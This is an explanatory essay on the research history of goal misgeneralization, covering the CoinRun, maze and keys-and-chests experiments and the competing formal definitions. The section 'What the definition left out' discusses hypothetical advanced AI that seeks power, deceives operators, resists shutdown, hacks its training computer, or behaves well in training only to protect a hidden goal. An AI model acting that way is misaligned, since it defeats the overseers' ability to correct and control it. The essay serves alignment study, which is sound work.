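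Even then, someone who assumed that the poor path was the robot's best effort would infer a different reward function from it. Defenders of the distinction replied that people usually have more evidence than the path, because they can give a system a little extra training on the new task, or change its instructions, and see whether the missing skill appears. The defenders also expected capability failures to become rarer as systems grew, and alignment failures to become worse. This forecast gave them a practical reason to separate the two, although they had no data to support it at the time.

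### Start from the objective or from the behaviour?

By 2020, Hubinger was using "objective robustness" to mean that a system keeps the intended goal after a distribution shift. "Inner alignment" was already ambiguous, because some people used it for any case of competent behaviour with a wrong goal, while Hubinger reserved it for mesa-optimizers. In 2021, members of the team that ran the coin experiment tried to clarify the terms and found that people were also dividing the alignment problem in two different ways.

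The objective-focused approach, which *Risks from Learned Optimization* follows, starts with what a model is trying to achieve. Designers first have to specify an objective that favours good behaviour in every situation the system could meet, then make sure the model adopts this objective and not another.

Rohin Shah, the DeepMind researcher who later led the work on *Goal Misgeneralization*, strongly preferred a generalization-focused approach. Under this approach, designers first have to get the behaviour they want on the training distribution, then make sure the model never behaves catastrophically on any input. Neither task is defined in terms of the model's objective. Shah had developed much of this approach himself, so his preference was not independent support for it.

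The hospital robot could be rewarded for reaching the laboratory or for reaching the green door. On the objective-focused approach, only the first reward specifies the goal correctly, because the two rewards differ once the laboratory moves. On Shah's approach, both are equally good because they produce the same robot. How a reward function would score situations outside training does not affect the result.

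The argument for the generalization-focused approach is strong, but the 2022 definition of goal misgeneralization did not fully adopt that approach. To distinguish goal misgeneralization from reward misspecification, an evaluator still has to ask how the training reward would score the behaviour after the distribution shift, which the generalization-focused approach does not require.

### When the objective only repeats the behaviour

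The objective-focused approach had a further problem with the behavioral objective, the goal that a system appears to pursue. *Risks from Learned Optimization* described it as the result of perfect inverse reinforcement learning. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain a system's behavior, and "perfect" means it has unlimited data about that behavior.

If the method also assumes that the system always acts optimally, it can explain anything. Let $\pi(s)$ be the action that a policy takes in situation $s$, and define a reward function

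$$R_\pi(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The policy earns the maximum reward at every step, whatever it does, so by this measure even the robot that brakes for reflections and gets stuck beside the lift pursues its objective perfectly. No system could lack the capability to pursue its behavioral objective, so every failure would count as a failure of the objective and none as a failure of capability. The objective would also be useless for prediction, since defining it would require knowing what the system would do in every situation, and anyone who knew that could already judge whether the system was safe.

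Limiting the data does not help much, because the robot's training trips fit both "laboratory" and "green door" and cannot settle which goal will guide it after the move. Another option is to allow for mistakes, so that the method identifies what the system is trying to do and not just what it does, but then someone has to decide what counts as a mistake. If the robot waits ten seconds beside the vending machine on every trip, its timing may be faulty, or waiting there may be part of what it learned to value.

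The team accepted that behaviour alone does not divide failures cleanly into two classes. They also thought that an advanced system might act on a complicated mixture of rules of thumb that worked in training, rather than on a simple objective. They therefore treated the distinction as a spectrum, from systems whose skills stop working to systems whose skills still work but serve the wrong end. They thought it more natural to say that the CoinRun agent had learned to avoid obstacles and was heading for the end of the level, though a critic could say that it had never learned the skill of fetching coins.

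That answer is good enough for CoinRun, where skill and goal show up in separate actions, but it helps less with a classifier, where both have to be inferred from a single label. In 2021, placing a system on the spectrum was also still a matter of judgement.

### An argument addressed to the robustness field

The team had formed through the AI Safety Camp, which organizes alignment research projects, so its first readers were alignment researchers. When the team presented the experiments to them in June 2021, it said the problem might already seem obvious to them. It intended the examples to help convince the wider machine learning field, particularly OOD robustness researchers, that the problem exists. The team hoped the examples would do for objective robustness what OpenAI's well-known demonstration of a boat-racing agent had done for reward misspecification. The agent went in circles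 collecting points and never finished the race.

The team chose the term "objective robustness" partly because many readers associated "inner alignment" with mesa-optimizers, and it did not want them to think these experiments were the first demonstration of one. It also hoped that clearer terms would make it easier to talk to other machine learning researchers, who knew ordinary robustness failures well.

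The preprint, which first appeared in May 2021, has the same purpose. Langosco and colleagues wrote there that they were introducing the problem to "a broader audience" in the hope of encouraging research on it. They classed objective robustness failures, along with adversarial examples, as types of OOD robustness failure. They then explained OOD robustness in the terms of its own literature, as the problem of getting the best worst-case performance over a set $\mathcal{F}$ of environments that the system might meet. For an agent, with $J_e(\pi)$ for the average reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $e$, this can be written

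$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{e \in \mathcal{F}} \; J_e(\pi)$$

No system can do well on arbitrary distributions, so $\mathcal{F}$ has to encode assumptions about what may change. In supervised learning, one assumption is that inputs may change but the relation between input and correct label stays fixed. Research on adversarial examples assumes this, since a picture of a cat with slightly altered pixels is still a picture of a cat. A causal alternative is that whatever produces the label stays fixed, while everything else about the input may change. Methods such as invariant risk minimization rely on this kind of assumption.

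CoinRun fits the causal version fairly well. Touching the coin earns 10 points wherever it is, so moving the coin does not change the mechanism that produces the reward. A robustness researcher could therefore read the experiment as a familiar exercise, in which $\mathcal{F}$ contains levels that the training environments did not represent. Langosco and colleagues called existing OOD research "largely complementary" to their own and suggested that its methods might help.

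They added that a model which relies on a spurious correlation can fail either incapably or capably. They argued that objective robustness deserved its own category because, like adversarial robustness, it had distinct causes and posed distinct problems. The comparison suited this audience, since adversarial robustness was already an established topic. They wrote that a better category might replace theirs as the theory improved or as researchers learned which problems occur in practice.

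Langosco and Sharkey describe the problem even more plainly in robustness terms in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an abstract for an ICML 2021 workshop. They call it a type of OOD robustness failure in their opening sentence. They explain the danger by comparing it with the usual robustness problems in the literature, in which a system fails to do anything useful. The abstract does not mention alignment, mesa-optimizers or advanced AI.

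### From objective robustness to goal misgeneralization

In 2022 the name changed from "objective robustness failure" to "goal misgeneralization". Langosco and colleagues thank Shah for proposing the new name and say they adopted it from DeepMind's then-forthcoming paper. The old name was easy to misread because "objective" can refer to either the reward function that designers write or the goal that a system learns. A reader might well take an objective robustness failure to be a badly written reward.

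The change from "objective robustness" to "goal misgeneralization" left some traces. In the ICML proceedings, Langosco and colleagues write that invariant predictors might help a model learn the true cause of its reward and "increase goal misgeneralization", although their argument implies a decrease. The sentence would make sense if it had originally said "objective robustness", which is a desirable property rather than a failure. A figure label also still describes an agent that ignores the coin as "fully objective nonrobust".

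The descriptions of some experiments also changed. In 2019, Matthew Barnett suggested a game about keys and chests as a simple environment for showing "mesa misalignment". By 2022, Langosco and colleagues were presenting the game as an example of an OOD failure in which the agent learns to value something that was only useful as a means. They state explicitly that their work does not demonstrate or address mesa-optimization.

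David Krueger of the University of Cambridge joined the team after the first preprint and made major contributions to the writing. He was lead author on a 2021 paper on risk extrapolation, a method for OOD generalization, so the team now included someone who published in the field it wanted to reach.

Krueger proposed a formal definition to replace the preprint's informal understanding of goals. Langosco and colleagues ask whether an agent's movements fit better with the pursuit of some goal or with fixed responses to what it observes. Goal misgeneralization requires that the agent gets low reward after the shift and that its behavior fits the pursuit of a goal better. This partly solves the problem that some behavioral objective can explain any behavior, because an agent that wanders at random can now count as having no goal. The 2018 term "reward-result gap", for the difference between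 what a model was trained for and what it appears to optimize, did not account for such agents. But the definition is hard to use outside small environments, because someone has to say in advance how plausible each possible goal is, and the calculation soon becomes intractable.

Langosco and colleagues also connected the problem to inverse reinforcement learning, one of the subject areas under which they presented the paper at ICML. Researchers in that area already knew that behaviour may not identify the reward behind it. Sometimes the ambiguity is harmless, as when doubling every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged. In other cases, two rewards fit everything an observer has seen but would lead to different behaviour in new situations. Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization can arise from this more serious kind of ambiguity. In inverse reinforcement learning, the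 observer cannot tell which reward an expert is pursuing, whereas in goal misgeneralization the agent receives the rewards itself, but its training does not distinguish the intended goal from the proxy.

### Comparing the versions

The wording of the main claim changed less than the new name might suggest.

| Version | Name of the failure | Classified as | Where it discusses serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
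| Preprint, 2021 | Objective robustness failure | OOD robustness failure | A statement on broader impact warns that capable agents with misaligned objectives could be catastrophic |
| Workshop abstract, ICML 2021 | Objective robustness failure | OOD robustness failure | The abstract mentions only "different risks" |
| Proceedings, ICML 2022 | Goal misgeneralization | OOD robustness failure | The introduction has a paragraph on advanced AI |
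| Revised preprint, September 2022 | Goal misgeneralization | OOD generalization failure | The introduction has the same paragraph, almost word for word |

The robustness label was in place a year before the main conference paper, so the team did not invent it for that submission. Langosco and colleagues still called the problem a "robustness failure" in the official ICML abstract, and changed this to "generalization failure" in a revision dated 7 September 2022, after the July conference. Unless the reviewers read a different draft, that change cannot have affected their decision.

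In a footnote to the revised text, Langosco and colleagues explain that they avoid the term "mesa-optimization" because they wanted to emphasize the connection to OOD generalization and did not want their account to depend on a notion of optimization. The footnote is direct evidence of what they intended, but it does not appear in the proceedings version. They also became slightly more cautious about the experiment. In the proceedings, the agent's behaviour "demonstrates" that it has learned to move right, while in the revision it "suggests" this.

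For most purposes, "robustness" and "generalization" are interchangeable here. Both 2022 texts define the term as performing well on test data with a different distribution from the training data. The 2021 preprint differs more substantially, since it described OOD robustness as worst-case performance over a whole set of environments. That description is closer to Shah's demand that a model never behave catastrophically on any input. Testing on one new distribution is far easier, but a good result provides little evidence about the worst case. For example, an agent that fetches every coin in a thousand altered levels may still do something harmful in a level that nobody has built.

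### What the definition left out

In their paragraph on advanced AI, Langosco and colleagues argue that a competent system with a misaligned goal may seek power or deceive its operators to achieve that goal. A highly advanced one might prevent people from shutting it down. They add that if complex tasks contain many proxies, it may be very hard to predict which objectives such systems will learn.

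The definition is narrower than this concern because it covers only failures after a distribution shift. Langosco and colleagues note that mesa-optimization could hypothetically lead to deception or power-seeking on the training distribution, but this would not count as goal misgeneralization, however competent the behaviour was. In 2021 an alignment researcher had raised a case of this kind against the generalization-focused approach, in which a model breaks into the computer that is training it and begins to do damage through the internet connection. This would happen during training, before any shift to later use, so a test that compares the two would start too late.

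A mesa-optimizer might also pursue the correct objective by unacceptable means. Langosco and colleagues give the example of a system that makes accurate predictions by issuing self-fulfilling prophecies. The system has the intended goal and earns a high reward, so it does not count as a failure under either part of the two-part distinction, even though its designers would not want it.

A deceptive model might behave well in training because good behaviour protects its real goal from correction, then act on that goal once it is in use. The OOD definition covers this case because the harm appears after a distribution shift, but it is hard to test for, since an evaluator would have to reproduce whatever cue the model uses to detect that training is over. Moving the coin in CoinRun is a simpler test because the researchers know which two cues they are separating.

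### What is known about the effect on reviewers

DeepMind's paper, *Goal Misgeneralization*, appeared as a preprint in October 2022 and approaches the subject from the other direction. Its abstract begins with the field of AI alignment and its concern with systems that pursue unintended goals, then introduces specification gaming, and only in the fourth sentence describes goal misgeneralization as a form of robustness failure. Shah had favoured the generalization-focused approach more strongly than most, so his group probably chose this opening more for its intended readers than because of any disagreement about the problem.

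Two papers are too few to show that the robustness wording is why one was accepted at a conference and the other remained a preprint. Nobody can tell from a preprint alone whether its authors wanted to publish it at a conference, and these two papers differ in much more than their opening sentences. Langosco and colleagues had new experiments and a formal definition, either of which might have persuaded reviewers however the work was described. ICML also accepted their paper with its paragraph on human disempowerment intact, so discussing alignment openly evidently did not disqualify it.

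*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, which discusses alignment throughout, appeared in 2024 at another leading conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations. It does not settle the question either, because reviewers may have been more familiar with alignment by then, and the title also presents the subject in terms familiar to machine learning researchers.

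The authors' intention to reach robustness researchers is well documented, but the effect of their wording on reviewers is an inference. The inference is plausible because the wording gave reviewers a recognizable test and earlier work for comparison. Referee reports would be much better evidence, especially if a reviewer had objected to the word "goal" or asked how the problem differed from shortcut learning.

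## The experiments published at ICML in 2022

Langosco and colleagues ran four experiments with the same design, each in a modified Procgen game. They trained an agent on levels where pursuing the intended goal or a proxy goal earned almost the same reward. Then, without further training, they tested it on levels where the two goals called for different behaviour.

The agents were ordinary neural networks that took the pixels on the screen as input, had no memory of earlier frames, and were trained with Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. An agent normally trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels, which took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. The behaviour was consistent across the ten random seeds that Langosco and colleagues tried.

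| Environment | Training levels | Test levels | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CoinRun** | Coin always at the far right | Coin in a random reachable place | Ran to the far right, usually past the coin |
| **Maze I** | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the top right corner |
| **Maze II** | The goal is a yellow line | A yellow gem and a red line | Went to the gem 89% of the time |
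| **Keys and Chests** | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected every key before opening the last chest |

The measurements vary in quality, and the paper's argument depends mostly on those from CoinRun, which count how levels ended. The Maze II result is a percentage from 102 trials. Maze I has reward curves, and Keys and Chests has one reward curve and a description of what the researchers saw.

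### CoinRun with the coin moved

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, in which the coin always lay at the far right of each level and was the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels like these and then moved the coin.

The researchers also tried the altered levels on a CoinRun agent that Jacob Hilton and colleagues had published in 2020, along with tools for seeing which parts of the screen raised its estimate of future reward. In normal levels, the coin seemed to raise that estimate. In the altered levels, this agent also ran to the end, unless it happened to hit the coin on the way. It had trained on an older version of the game with slightly different graphics, so the coin was not the only difference from training. Still, the failure was already present in a public model, and nobody had a reason to notice it in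 the unaltered game.

Langosco and colleagues counted a level as a capability failure if the agent died or got stuck, and as a goal failure if it reached the end without the coin.

The 2021 preprint and the ICML text differ on where Koch, Langosco and colleagues counted the deaths. In the preprint, both counts come from levels with random coins. In the ICML text, the deaths come from the training levels, where the coin is usually at the end, and only the missed coins come from the altered levels. If the ICML text is right, the capability count measures how well the agent plays in familiar conditions, and does not show whether it stayed skilled after the shift. The main finding doesn't depend on this, because reaching the end of an altered level itself shows the agent's skill.

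Next, the researchers trained a series of agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the training levels. When the coin was random in 2% of levels, goal misgeneralization fell sharply. In the 2021 results, it fell to about a third of its former rate. Randomizing the coin's position in more levels reduced it further.

Changing its goal would have earned the agent very little extra reward. Suppose an agent that ignores coins misses 70% of the randomly placed ones, like Agent B in the earlier example. With random coins in 2% of levels, it loses 0.02 × 0.7 × 10 = 0.14 points per level, so its training average is 9.86 instead of 10. Anyone watching only the average would hardly see a difference between this agent and one that pursues the coin.

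In the 2021 results, the share of levels in which the agent died or got stuck rose as randomly placed coins became more common. Perhaps fetching a coin from an awkward ledge is harder than running to the right. An average reward would have combined this rise with the fall in missed coins.

DeepMind's *Goal Misgeneralization* reports a successful replication, in which coins spread over the last fifth of each training level were enough to make the agent seek coins anywhere. Later attempts to fix the problem, such as the one in *CoinRun* (2023), also start by retraining the standard agent on the original set-up.

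The coin may have slightly influenced even the worst agent, which had only seen coins at the end of the level. That agent missed the coin less often than the base rate for an invisible coin would predict. But deaths would explain some of this gap if the baseline leaves them out, because a level where the agent dies before reaching the end can't count as goal misgeneralization.

### Testing the policy against the value estimate

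The network has two outputs. The actor, which is the policy, chooses the next move. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come. In training, the algorithm makes a move more likely if it turned out better than the critic predicted. For a single move from situation $s$ to situation $s'$ with reward $r$, that difference is

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

where $V$ is the critic's estimate and $\gamma$, here 0.999, makes later rewards count slightly less. After training, the policy chooses moves without consulting the critic, so the two can disagree. A wrong goal might therefore come from a critic that values the wrong thing, or from a policy that fails to follow a good critic.

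To test the critic, Langosco and colleagues collected 950 images from the beginning, middle and end of levels and from beyond the end, with and without a coin in view. The critic's estimate was much higher at the end than at the beginning or middle, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. A high estimate near the end is reasonable because the coin was always there in training, but the critic gave about the same estimate to images of the end without a coin, where there was no reward left to earn.

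They also mapped which pixels the estimate was most sensitive to. The end wall mattered at least as much as the coin, though they say the coin may have mattered somewhat. These maps are weaker evidence than the averages, because it was often unclear whether a pixel raised or lowered the estimate. Buzzsaws, which kill the agent, sometimes seemed to raise it.

To test the policy, they made the end wall passable. The critic's estimate peaked just to the left of the wall, so a policy that followed the critic would stop there, or come back after overshooting. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time. If those runs were independent, the true rate of exceptions is probably below 3%.

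Three different goals fitted the training levels equally well. The reward was for touching the coin, the critic had come to value the end wall, and the policy moved right. In the paper's words, the policy had learned a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". Changing only the critic so that it valued coins might therefore not be enough.

The passable wall also shows how to narrow down a behavioral objective by building a level in which two candidates would lead to different behaviour. Before this test, "reach the tall wall" explained the agent's behaviour as well as "move right" did. Other candidates remain, such as "move away from the start", which would also fit all 114 runs because the character always starts on the far left. Langosco and colleagues say that showing one plausible proxy is enough for their purposes.

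### Cheese in the corner

In Maze I, the agent is a mouse that earns its reward by reaching a piece of cheese. Software generates a new maze for each level, but in training the cheese was always in the top right corner. When Langosco and colleagues put the cheese in random places, the mouse still went to that corner.

They then trained more agents with the cheese anywhere inside a region around the corner, widening the region step by step to size 16. Results on fully random mazes improved as the region grew, but the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. This surprised them, because by then the corner was no longer a perfect guide to the cheese.

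This result looks at odds with CoinRun, where placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels was enough for a large improvement. The difference is probably because the two experiments added different kinds of variety. A randomly placed coin can lie anywhere in the level, which makes "move right" the wrong strategy for that level. Cheese a few squares from the corner is still in the top right, so heading there remains a good way to start. The amount of variation in training seems to matter less than whether the variation ever makes the proxy fail badly.

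Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the internals of one of these networks in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. It had trained with the cheese inside a 5-by-5 area at the corner. They tested it in about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and the corner forked, and it reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances, including the one between the cheese and the fork, predicted its behavior with 82.4% accuracy. They also found 11 channels inside the network that tracked the cheese, and they could often send the mouse to a spot they chose by changing a single number out of 32,768.

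This network differs from the one in the main experiment, which was trained with the cheese always in the corner. Mini and colleagues conclude that their network pursues both goals and that the layout of the maze influences which one it follows. A system can therefore partly keep the intended goal, a case that the top row of the hospital robot's table leaves out.

### Yellow gem or red line

CoinRun and Maze I test whether the agent pursues a position or an object, while Maze II tests whether it follows colour or shape. The agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random, then tested in mazes containing a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which exclude mazes where it could reach the gem only by crossing the line. The 2021 version instead describes training on a yellow gem and testing with a yellow star and a red gem, but the agent followed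 colour there too.

Whether this is a failure depends on what the designers wanted. The agent has the wrong goal if they wanted it to collect lines, but it generalized perfectly if they wanted it to collect yellow things. The training reward favours neither reading, so Langosco and colleagues call the behaviour goal misgeneralization only on the assumption that the agent was meant to collect lines.

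Some of the agent's apparent preference for the gem may also have had little to do with colour or shape, because the agent often could not see the line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that the game shrinks its picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent sees it. This erased the line completely in about half the mazes, but erased the gem in only about a fifth.

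In a rebuilt maze where both objects stayed visible, the first agent again preferred the yellow gem to a red line. The next test used 100 agents that differed only in their random seed. Most still chose the gem over the red line, but many preferred a green line to the gem.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek base their explanation on the separate red, green and blue channels of a computer image, in which yellow is red plus green. An agent can learn to find a yellow line using either the red or the green channel, since both work in training. A green line does not appear in the red channel, so an agent that relies on red goes to the gem. An agent that relies on green can detect both objects, and often goes to the line. An apparent preference for shape or colour would then come from an arbitrary choice of channel. This explanation fits a good deal of the data but not all of it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek could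 not explain why agents trained on a red line, which appears in only one channel against a black background, still split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem.

More recent work found the opposite tendency on colour. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in small mazes and then offered them pairs of objects. Shape tended to guide the agents' choices more than colour did. The 89% therefore applies to one set-up and its images, and does not establish a general rule about what networks prefer.

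Brown and Young do support the more basic assumption that such agents have something like preferences. For each agent, they gave every object a score, so that the chance of choosing one object over another depended only on the difference between their scores. The scores correctly predicted which object was chosen more often in 89.7% of pairs not used to fit them, although nothing in training required the agents to be this consistent.

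### Too many keys

Keys and Chests has no perfect proxy. The agent walks through a maze, picks up keys and earns a reward for each chest it opens. Opening a chest uses up one key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, and the ratio was reversed in the test.

In a training level with three keys and six chests, the number of keys limits how many chests the agent can open, so an agent that cares mainly about keys and opens chests as it passes them will do well. Keys also come sooner and more often than rewards, and Langosco and colleagues suggest that this made them easier to learn to value. In a test level with six keys and three chests, the last three keys are worthless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all six before opening the last chest.

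An agent that fetches three useless keys before opening the last chest still earns every available reward, but later. If the detour takes 50 steps, the discount factor of 0.999 reduces the value of the last reward by about 5%. The published curve shows much lower reward in the test levels than in training, so something else must have gone wrong.

Langosco and colleagues observed that the agent occasionally spent the rest of a level trying to reach the pictures of the keys it was carrying, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. This is consistent with valuing keys, but an agent that cannot tell a key from a picture of a key in its own inventory also lacks a skill. The behavior therefore doesn't fit neatly into either goal misgeneralization or capability failure. Without a count of how each level ended, we can't tell from the reward curve how much each failure contributed.

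*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a related difficulty in defining a proxy goal for this game, and reports the average number of keys the agent carries instead.

### A test for having a goal

In all four games, a person watched the agent and judged that it was pursuing something. Krueger's formal definition, Definition 2.1 in the ICML paper, turns that judgement into a calculation. It borrows from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which compares describing a system as a device, which follows a rule linking each input to an output, with describing it as an agent, whose moves follow from a goal. A falling stone is easier to predict with physics than by supposing that it wants to reach the ground, because that wish would not explain why its path is a parabola. A Go program is easier to describe as wanting to win than by listing millions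 of network weights.

Let $\tau$ be a trajectory, the record of what a system saw and did. Langosco and colleagues ask how probable $\tau$ is if the system is an agent with some unknown goal $R$, and how probable it is if the system is a device following some unknown rule $d$:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R) \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

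The weights $\eta$ are priors, meaning how plausible each goal or rule is before observing the system. The two sums are the agent mixture and the device mixture. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the shifted environment is low and, on average over its trajectories there, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$.

They tried this out on a grid of 20 by 20 squares, where a goal is a square to reach. An agent takes a best move towards its goal with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and some other move otherwise, and the calculation averages over all values of $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1. A device reacts only to the kind of square in front of it. If agents and devices are equally likely at the outset, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a trajectory came from an agent:

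$$P(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) + p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}$$

The first three columns of figures below come from the ICML paper. The last column follows from how its authors constructed each case.

| Trajectory | $-\ln p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\ln p_{\text{dev}}$ | $P(\text{agent})$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **As in training** | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 | High |
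| **Goes to the old goal** | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 | Low |
| **Lost its skill** | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 | Mostly low |
| **Goes to the new goal** | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 | High |

A smaller number in the first two columns means a better explanation. For the policy that goes to the old goal, the agent mixture's number is lower by 30 − 14.1 = 15.9, which makes the path about eight million times more probable under the agent mixture. For the policy that lost its skill, the device mixture's number is lower by 3, so the probability of an agent is $1/(1+e^{3})$, or about 0.05. The paper reports 0.0674, which corresponds to a difference of about 2.6. This is consistent with the table, which rounds both figures to whole numbers, so the true difference could be anything from 2 to 4.

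The test separates the policy that lost its skill from the other three. It can't distinguish a policy that competently goes to the wrong square from one that competently goes to the right one, because both plainly have a goal. Reward does distinguish them, but reward alone would group the wrong-square policy with the one that lost its skill. Applying the definition therefore requires both measurements, and a standard OOD score provides only one.

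Langosco and colleagues constructed the paths in the table themselves instead of generating them with a neural network. They used shortest paths for the three competent cases. For the lost skill, they used a walk of 50 random moves, which switched to the correct route if it happened to cross it. A path of 50 moves chosen at random from four directions has probability $4^{-50}$, and $-\ln 4^{-50}$ is 69.3, almost exactly the device figure. The table therefore shows that the formula can distinguish a perfect route from nearly random movement. A policy that walks sensibly for a while and then gets stuck would be a harder and more realistic test.

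Surprisingly, the formula also attributes a very simple proxy, walking 15 steps in a straight line across an open grid of this size, to a device rather than an agent. One rule, "if the way ahead is clear, keep going", covers every step, and in the version by Orseau and colleagues the device mixture gives the walk a probability of $3!\,15!/18!$, or 1 in 816. The agent mixture divides its probability among 400 possible goals, so a goal at the end of the walk contributes only 1/400 × 1/16, or 1 in 6,400. Counting the four squares beyond it as well raises the total to 1 in 1,280. The probability of an agent is therefore about 0.39.

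That matters because the passable wall test suggested that the CoinRun policy was to "keep moving right." Under Definition 2.1, this policy, the paper's best-known example of a wrong goal, might have no goal. The real game is harder to judge because the character also jumps over chasms and dodges enemies, and a device that did this would need many more rules. Langosco and colleagues calculated the mixtures only for the grid.

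They admit that a prior over goals is hard to choose and that the calculation soon becomes intractable. The grid also illustrates both limits. It has 400 goals of the form "reach this square", but if a goal can be any combination of squares, there are $2^{400}$ goals, a number with 121 digits. They add that some systems, such as groups of agents acting together, don't fit neatly into the division between agents and devices.

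### Rewards that training cannot tell apart

Langosco and colleagues call varied training and the existence of a proxy goal necessary but not sufficient for goal misgeneralization. They argue that a proxy is necessary because a policy that earned high reward in training must be pursuing something that correlated with reward there.

They consider both conditions easy to meet, since almost any realistic task needs varied training and complex environments contain many proxies. Whether the failure occurs then depends mostly on the inductive biases of the network and its training algorithm, meaning which of several equally good solutions they tend to find. They expect an agent to favour proxies that use simpler features than the intended goal or that give reward more often. In the preprint, Koch and colleagues add, though none of the four experiments tests it, that a larger network might do better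 when the true reward is hard to predict, because it can model that reward more accurately.

Langosco and colleagues compare goal misgeneralization with inverse reinforcement learning, drawing on two kinds of ambiguity named in Amin and Singh's *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Representational unidentifiability, in which two rewards lead to the same behaviour in every environment, is harmless. Goal misgeneralization arises from experimental unidentifiability, in which two rewards fit everything observed so far but lead to different behaviour in other environments.

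Amin and Singh show that experiments can remove the second kind. Write $K(E, \pi)$ for all the rewards under which the observed policy $\pi$ would be the best one in environment $E$. After $n$ environments, only the rewards that belong to every such set remain:

$$K = \bigcap_{i=1}^{n} K(E_i, \pi_i)$$

If the observer can change how actions lead from one state to another, a few well-chosen environments are enough to identify the reward, apart from the harmless differences. Placing coins at random has a similar effect for the CoinRun agent. When every coin is at the far right, "touch the coin" and "go right" both fit the rewards, however many levels the agent plays, but a coin on a ledge in the middle rules out "go right".

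The guarantee doesn't carry over to trained agents, though. Amin and Singh assume an expert that has one fixed reward and acts optimally for it in every environment. The mouse that Mini and colleagues studied went to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others, so neither a reward for cheese nor a reward for the corner would explain all of its choices. In reinforcement learning, the evidence also has to change the agent. One level with a misplaced coin would logically be enough for an observer to rule out "go right", but the CoinRun agents needed random coins in a few percent of their levels before they mostly stopped acting on it.

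## DeepMind's wider definition and the cases that strain it, October 2022

Langosco and colleagues defined goal misgeneralization only for agents trained by reinforcement learning. DeepMind's October 2022 paper, *Goal Misgeneralization*, extends the term to any system that learns from data, such as an image classifier, a language model or a small program that books flights. It also adds the condition that the system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. Otherwise, the failure counts as capability misgeneralization, even if the system appears to be pursuing a goal.

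### Two settings that fit the same data

The definition starts from the standard picture of misgeneralization, which matches the underspecification D'Amour and colleagues had described two years earlier. A learning algorithm searches a family of functions $f_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for adjustable numbers such as a network's weights, for one that scores well on the training data. Two settings, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, may both score well on the training data but behave differently on the test data.

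The paper's appendix illustrates the idea with a flight-booking assistant whose only adjustable numbers are its weights on cost, stops and night travel. The assistant learns weights that would predict the past choices of a user named Alice. Alice's true weights are −1 for each unit of cost, −5 for each stop and −3 for flying at night. The assistant happens to learn 1, −5 and 2, so it favors high prices and night flights. The first three rows below show one of the choices it learned from, and the last two show an invented new choice.

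| Flight | Cost | Stops | Night | Score with Alice's weights | Score with learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Training, Alice's choice** | 7 | 0 | Yes | −10 | 9 |
| **Training** | 4 | 1 | Yes | −12 | 1 |
| **Training** | 8 | 1 | No | −13 | 3 |
| **New** | 4 | 0 | No | −4 | 4 |
| **New** | 8 | 0 | Yes | −11 | 10 |

Both sets of weights rank the flight Alice chose in training first, because it is the only one without a stop. In the new choice, neither flight has a stop. Alice would take the cheap daytime flight, but the assistant books the expensive night flight.

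*Goal Misgeneralization* counts a system as capable of a task in some setting if someone could tune it to do the task well there much faster than they could train a new system from scratch. The system's behaviour is consistent with a goal if it does well at that goal without any tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in a new setting, the system is capable of the intended goal but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. The definition does not require the system to represent a goal internally.

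The flight assistant's capabilities are easier to determine than those of most real systems. The appendix assumes that "quick tuning" means changing the three numbers. The assistant is then capable of serving Alice, because someone could set the numbers to −1, −5 and −3. It is not capable of choosing the trip with the fewest daytime flights, because none of its three features counts those.

### What light tuning would have to show

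The definition of capability comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), OpenAI's paper on Codex, a model that writes programs. Under this definition, a model is capable of a task if people can get it to do the task by rewording the prompt, by fine-tuning (further training) on far less data than the original training used, or by altering the model's internals directly. In one test, OpenAI gave Codex 158 programming problems, each preceded by correct solutions to other problems, subtly buggy solutions, or no solutions. Codex wrote buggy code when the examples were buggy. If the same model writes correct code after correct examples, it is capable of writing correct code even when buggy examples lead it to write bad code.

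DeepMind's team called its definition provisional and hoped someone would find a better one. It classifies some failures differently from Langosco and colleagues' definition. Suppose the hospital robot that drives to the old green door had never learned to use a lift. Langosco and colleagues would still count its failure as goal misgeneralization, because the robot pursues a goal and earns a low reward. Under DeepMind's definition, it is a capability failure unless a little extra training would teach the robot to use the lift, because without that ability even a robot with the right goal would not have reached the laboratory.

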